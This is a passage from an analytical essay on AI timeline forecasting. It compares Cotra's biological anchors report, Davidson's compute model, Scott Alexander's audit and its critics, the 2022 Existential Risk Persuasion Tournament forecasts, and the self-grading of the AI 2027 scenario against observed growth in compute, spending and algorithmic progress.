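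The hardware came first partly because running a mind-like program takes far less computing than training one. A machine at Moravec's 10¹³ operations a second would need about 1,000 years to do the 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP that trained GPT-3. Moravec forecast when people could afford to run a brain-sized program, but didn't estimate how much computing it would take to produce one. Cotra's biological anchors method at least starts from the computing needed for training.

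### What Cotra and Davidson expected of the inputs

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's audit of Cotra's forecast, relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the assumptions in Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data. Alexander concludes that Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computing but badly underestimated algorithmic progress. They expected gains of about 30% a year, while the later estimate was about 200%, which means tripling each year.

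Alexander and Crox give different totals for the growth of effective compute.

| Source | Expected growth per year | Observed growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander's audit | 3.6× | 10.7× |
| Crox's update of Davidson's model | About 2.5× | About 12× |

The observed figures differ only because Alexander multiplies threefold algorithmic progress by 3.6-fold growth in physical compute, while Crox multiplies it by fourfold growth. The expected figures are harder to reconcile. In Davidson's model, the world economy grows 3% a year, the share of it spent on chips grows 19%, and the share of those chips used for training grows 55%, so physical compute grows 1.9-fold. Software improves about 1.23-fold, which brings the total to 2.3. Population growth and better chips add a little more, which supports Crox's figure of 2.5.

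Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 give a similar answer. She assumed that spending would double every two years, the price of computing would halve every two and a half, and the compute required would halve every two to three and a half. Together, these imply that effective compute would grow by a factor of 2.3 to 2.6 a year. Alexander's 3.6 may be a slip, since it is also his figure for the observed growth of physical compute. It could also be an average that includes the years before 2025, when Cotra expected much faster growth.

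Her forecast for those early years was remarkably good. She expected a $1 billion training run by 2025. In 2022 she raised her estimate of the computing a dollar would buy, because chips had improved, large companies paid less than she had assumed, and developers were using their chips more efficiently. Undoing those changes leaves roughly 3 to 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in her original forecast, and so a record run of 3 to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4, in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. (The two parts of the forecast were less accurate than their product, because runs cost less than $1 billion and a dollar bought more.)

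The growth rate has a large effect on the date. Alexander puts the distance from GPT-3 to the threshold at about twelve orders of magnitude. At a constant annual growth factor *G*, reaching the threshold takes 12 / log₁₀ *G* years.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Years to cross | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 30.2 | 2050 |
| 3.6× | 21.6 | 2041 |
| 10.7× | 11.7 | 2031 |
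| 12× | 11.1 | 2031 |

The first row gives Cotra's own median of 2050, which is another reason to prefer 2.5 as the expected figure. If 2.5 is right, the error was larger than Alexander's numbers imply. After five years, effective compute that grows 12-fold a year is about 2,500 times higher than if it had grown 2.5-fold. With Alexander's figures of 10.7 and 3.6, the difference is about 230 times.

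Measured in orders of magnitude, underestimated algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the gap in Alexander's totals but only a little over half of the gap in Crox's. The rest comes from physical compute, which grew twice as fast as Davidson expected. So Alexander's praise for the spending forecast fits Cotra's figure for 2025 better than Davidson's growth rate.

Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers, but Crox also lowered the model's threshold from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. He based the new threshold on a guess that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, a figure he called hard to ground in evidence. Epoch AI's growth rates alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034, and the new threshold alone moved it to 2032. Together they gave late 2028, and allowing for a slowdown in spending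 brought the average of his scenarios to about 2030. Around half of the correction therefore comes from Crox's guess rather than from better data on the inputs.

### Why 30% a year was too low

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. She relied mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image classifiers until each matched AlexNet's performance. The AlexNet figure of about 1.7-fold, or 68%, progress a year comes from that study.

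Measured progress depends heavily on the target, so AlexNet was a poor choice for this purpose, though almost nothing else was available. By 2019 AlexNet was an easy target and researchers had already found most of the large savings, whereas companies training frontier models are always working on hard targets.

Cotra then reduced the 68% to about 30%. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on a simple benchmark, but nobody could yet train a transformative model and measure improvements on it. Such a model might also need progress in vision, language and movement at once. A summary of progress in six other areas of computing gave her some support, as it suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. She said some readers might reasonably raise the figure instead.

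If physical compute grows 1.9-fold a year, an increase of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 30 years with algorithmic progress of 30% a year, 24 years with 68%, and 16 years with 200%. Her adjustment therefore added six years to the forecast, and even without it the study would have made the forecast eight years too late.

A range would have helped more than a better single number. Equal weights on those three rates would have given a one in three chance of a crossing by about 2036, even with Cotra's slow growth in physical compute. Her model gave less than a 10% chance of a date as early as the median Alexander now considers normal. A couple of years after the report, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety group Apollo Research argued that the model was overconfident because it used fixed values for algorithmic progress and the price of computing. He also guessed correctly that algorithms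 would improve faster than the model assumed.

### Whether the method failed

Alexander counts a forecast as a success for the method if it comes out roughly right after one or two corrections. Progress since 2020 has come largely from compute, and researchers have been able to express most other improvements as a multiple of it. But according to a critical reply to his essay, Cotra was wrong, Yudkowsky was right, and the detail in her report gave false comfort because nobody knew enough to estimate its central quantities.

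The reply's best argument is that a rough estimate can be trusted only if none of its guesses is far off. Suppose a calculation multiplies five guesses, each typically wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, the answer is typically wrong by a factor of 2^√5, or 4.7, which is tolerable. This no longer holds if a single guess is wrong by a factor of a million. An estimate of how many people buy cars involves only guesses of the first sort, but an estimate of how much computing evolution needed, made mostly by counting worms, may include a guess that is much further off.

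Alexander had defended the strange anchors by arguing that the highest and lowest cancel out, so using only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. The critic compared this to an economist who forecasts 2.5% growth but whose range runs from the Second Coming to the arrival of generous aliens. Those extremes would also cancel out, but a prime minister would still be right to distrust the central forecast. The comparison is unfair to Cotra, who gave reasons for every anchor, but the critic is right that cancellation is not evidence that the central estimate is correct.

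They also disagree about reasoning models, which use much more compute to answer a question. Yudkowsky had expected a new approach to overtake calculations based on the old one. The critic thinks reasoning models were such an approach, since they let OpenAI make large gains with GPT-5 without the usual hundredfold increase in training compute. Alexander accepts that the length of tasks AI systems can do began to rise faster around 2024. But he considers the change too small to matter much over twelve orders of magnitude, and notes that it affected a quantity Cotra was not measuring.

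That last point supports the critic as much as it does Alexander, because a method can fail by measuring the wrong quantity. But reasoning models do not seem to have replaced the old approach, because developers still start from a large pre-trained model, and very long answers can cost more than hiring a person.

Researchers could test this by training models of several sizes with and without the extra training in reasoning. If that training helped each model as much as, say, ten times the pre-training compute would have, it would be ordinary algorithmic progress, and Cotra's framework could account for it. The critic would have the better case if the benefit grew steeply with size, or if the models learned to do tasks that no amount of extra pre-training made possible. The amount of compute needed for the first transformative system would be stronger evidence. A system that needed 10³⁵ FLOP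 in 2020 terms would fit the anchors well, while one built on a new principle with 10²⁷ FLOP would show that Yudkowsky was right.

Until the outcome is known, people who call Cotra wrong about the date are comparing her forecast with what people expect today. Her model gave about an 8% chance that companies could afford the necessary compute by 2030. If we treat that as a forecast of transformative AI itself, we can compare it with a forecast that gives a 50% chance by the same date. The arrival of transformative AI by 2030 would favour the 50% forecast by about 6 to 1, while its failure to arrive by then would favour Cotra's by only 1.8 to 1.

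Yudkowsky's forecast is harder to score. He argued that either deep learning would succeed sooner than Cotra expected, or people would invent something better well before the 2050s. Alexander thinks the first has happened and credits Yudkowsky for it. Yudkowsky was right about the direction of Cotra's error, but his argument would have fitted an arrival in 2028 or 2045 equally well.

Another critic suspected that social pressure had shaped Cotra's conclusion, and that she would have lowered one input if another had been higher, to keep the date respectable. His evidence was her 2022 revision, in which several separate changes all brought the date forward while opinion around her was also shifting toward earlier dates. Alexander replied that she had little freedom in choosing the input that proved wrong, because she had only one suitable study. Neither can prove his case, but forecasters can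 guard against this pressure by committing to their inputs before they calculate a date.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. It had 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters, who had done well on shorter-range questions in earlier tournaments. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar compared their median forecasts with Cotra's. The last column below adds more recent estimates.

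| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 | Above both by 2023 |
| Time for FLOP per dollar to double | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.7 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | Above $35 million by 2023 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | About 7 months |
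| Time for the compute required to halve | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | About 8 or 9 months |

The superforecasters made their predictions two years after Cotra's report and for an earlier date, yet some of those predictions proved wrong within a year. By one estimate, OpenAI spent about $400 million training GPT-4.5, which it released in early 2025. That is eleven times the superforecasters' figure and two fifths of Cotra's.

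Some of the gap comes from differences between the questions. Forecasters in the tournament predicted the retail price of a chip, while Cotra allowed for the two- to threefold discounts that large buyers get. The tournament's question on algorithms covered only image classification, and the superforecasters were closer than Cotra on that question. The doubling times describe growth over decades, so a few fast years do not prove them wrong.

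But participants also made plain mistakes. Some worked from old data and forecast that the cheapest computing in 2024 would cost more than it already did in 2022. Many forecast the cost of training runs by estimating the current cost and adding a modest increase. A doubling time of 8.4 years amounts to 9% growth a year, which is typical of a growing industry. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's total spending on compute rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Total spending includes the cost of training runs, though it doesn't measure the cost of a single run.

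When Hadshar put the superforecasters' inputs into Cotra's model, the chance that someone could afford the required compute by 2050 fell from 46% to 20%, and the median date moved from 2050 to about 2090. Their forecast of slow growth in spending caused more of the delay than any other input, as it did in her test of Epoch AI's Direct Approach. So the forecasters with the best general records produced a much later date than Cotra mostly because their spending forecast was further off than hers.

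Their forecasts of AI itself were inconsistent, as Hadshar showed in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance of economic growth above 15% in some year before 2070, but only 3% for the same event before 2100. A single consistent forecaster could not give both answers, because the period before 2100 includes the period before 2070. The AI experts' answers were more inconsistent, at 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100. Only the 2070 question called the event "transformative AI", so the label seems to have changed the answers. Several teams argued for late dates because Kurzweil and others had been wrong before.

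By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. They covered subjects including AI benchmarks, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall. The experts did better on AI by one measure, the average probability each group had assigned to the AI advances that later happened. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, gives this as 24.6% for experts and 9.7% for superforecasters.

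These averages leave out advances that people expected but that did not happen, so a forecaster who gave every possible advance a 90% chance would beat both groups. Still, both averages are low enough that participants seem to have underestimated AI. In 2026 the institute said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its newer panel is also substantially underestimating progress.

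### A forecast that was too fast

The scenario *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, described month by month how AI might develop until the end of 2027, with numbers that anyone could check. In early 2026, the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that the quantities forecast for the first year were moving at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a milestone 24 months into the scenario would take about 37 months.

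The results behind this average vary widely. AI companies' revenue has grown faster than the scenario predicted, but progress was much slower on "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up the work of AI researchers. The AI Futures Project attributes this largely to overestimating uplift in early 2025. It published the scenario before METR released a study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. The group now thinks that uplift only reached about its original early 2025 estimate in late 2025.

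If a forecast starts from a wrong estimate of the present, its predicted growth rate can look less accurate than it was. Suppose forecasters think AI makes researchers 1.2 times as productive and expect 1.5 a year later, but the true figure rises from 1.05 to 1.25. Measured from their original estimate, productivity has risen by 0.05 instead of 0.3, a sixth of the predicted pace. Measured from the true starting figure, it has risen by 0.2, two thirds of the predicted pace. The second measure is a better guide to how fast AI is improving, and the first is a better guide to how far the world is from what the scenario predicted.

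The 65% is the forecasters' grade of their own work, and it depends on how they weighted very different quantities. It covers only 2025, so it leaves out the acceleration METR found at Anthropic in October 2026. Even so, few forecasters publish enough numbers to be graded this way.

### Errors that recur

The tournament and *AI 2027* both used out-of-date starting points, which shifted their forecasts in opposite directions. Such errors usually move a forecast date much less than errors in growth rates do. For example, spending grows tenfold in 8 years if it doubles every 2.5 years, but takes 28 years if it doubles every 8.4.

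Forecasters have also tended to assume that unusually fast growth will soon return to a normal rate. Cotra expected spending growth to slow sharply after 2025, Davidson assumed slow growth from the start, and the superforecasters made this assumption most strongly. All of them expected the slowdown too early, and they had little evidence about when it would come. The assumption is sensible in most fields, and exponential growth in spending does have to end eventually.

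Several of the errors were in the same direction because they had a common cause. When AI began to look profitable, companies bought more chips, trained for longer and hired more people to improve the algorithms. Someone who had not foreseen the boom would have underestimated all three. This is why Cotra's smaller mistakes added to her large one instead of offsetting it, though Alexander, who noted the pattern, attributes it to bad luck. The outbreak forecasters of 2020 and 2021 had a similar problem, because a new wave made many of their assumptions wrong at once.

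Judging by the inputs that can now be checked, Cotra's main error in the biological anchors report was to expect too little. Many critics had argued that the report's numbers were too uncertain to take seriously, and acted as though nothing unusual would happen for decades. The numbers were uncertain, but that meant the forecast could be wrong in either direction.
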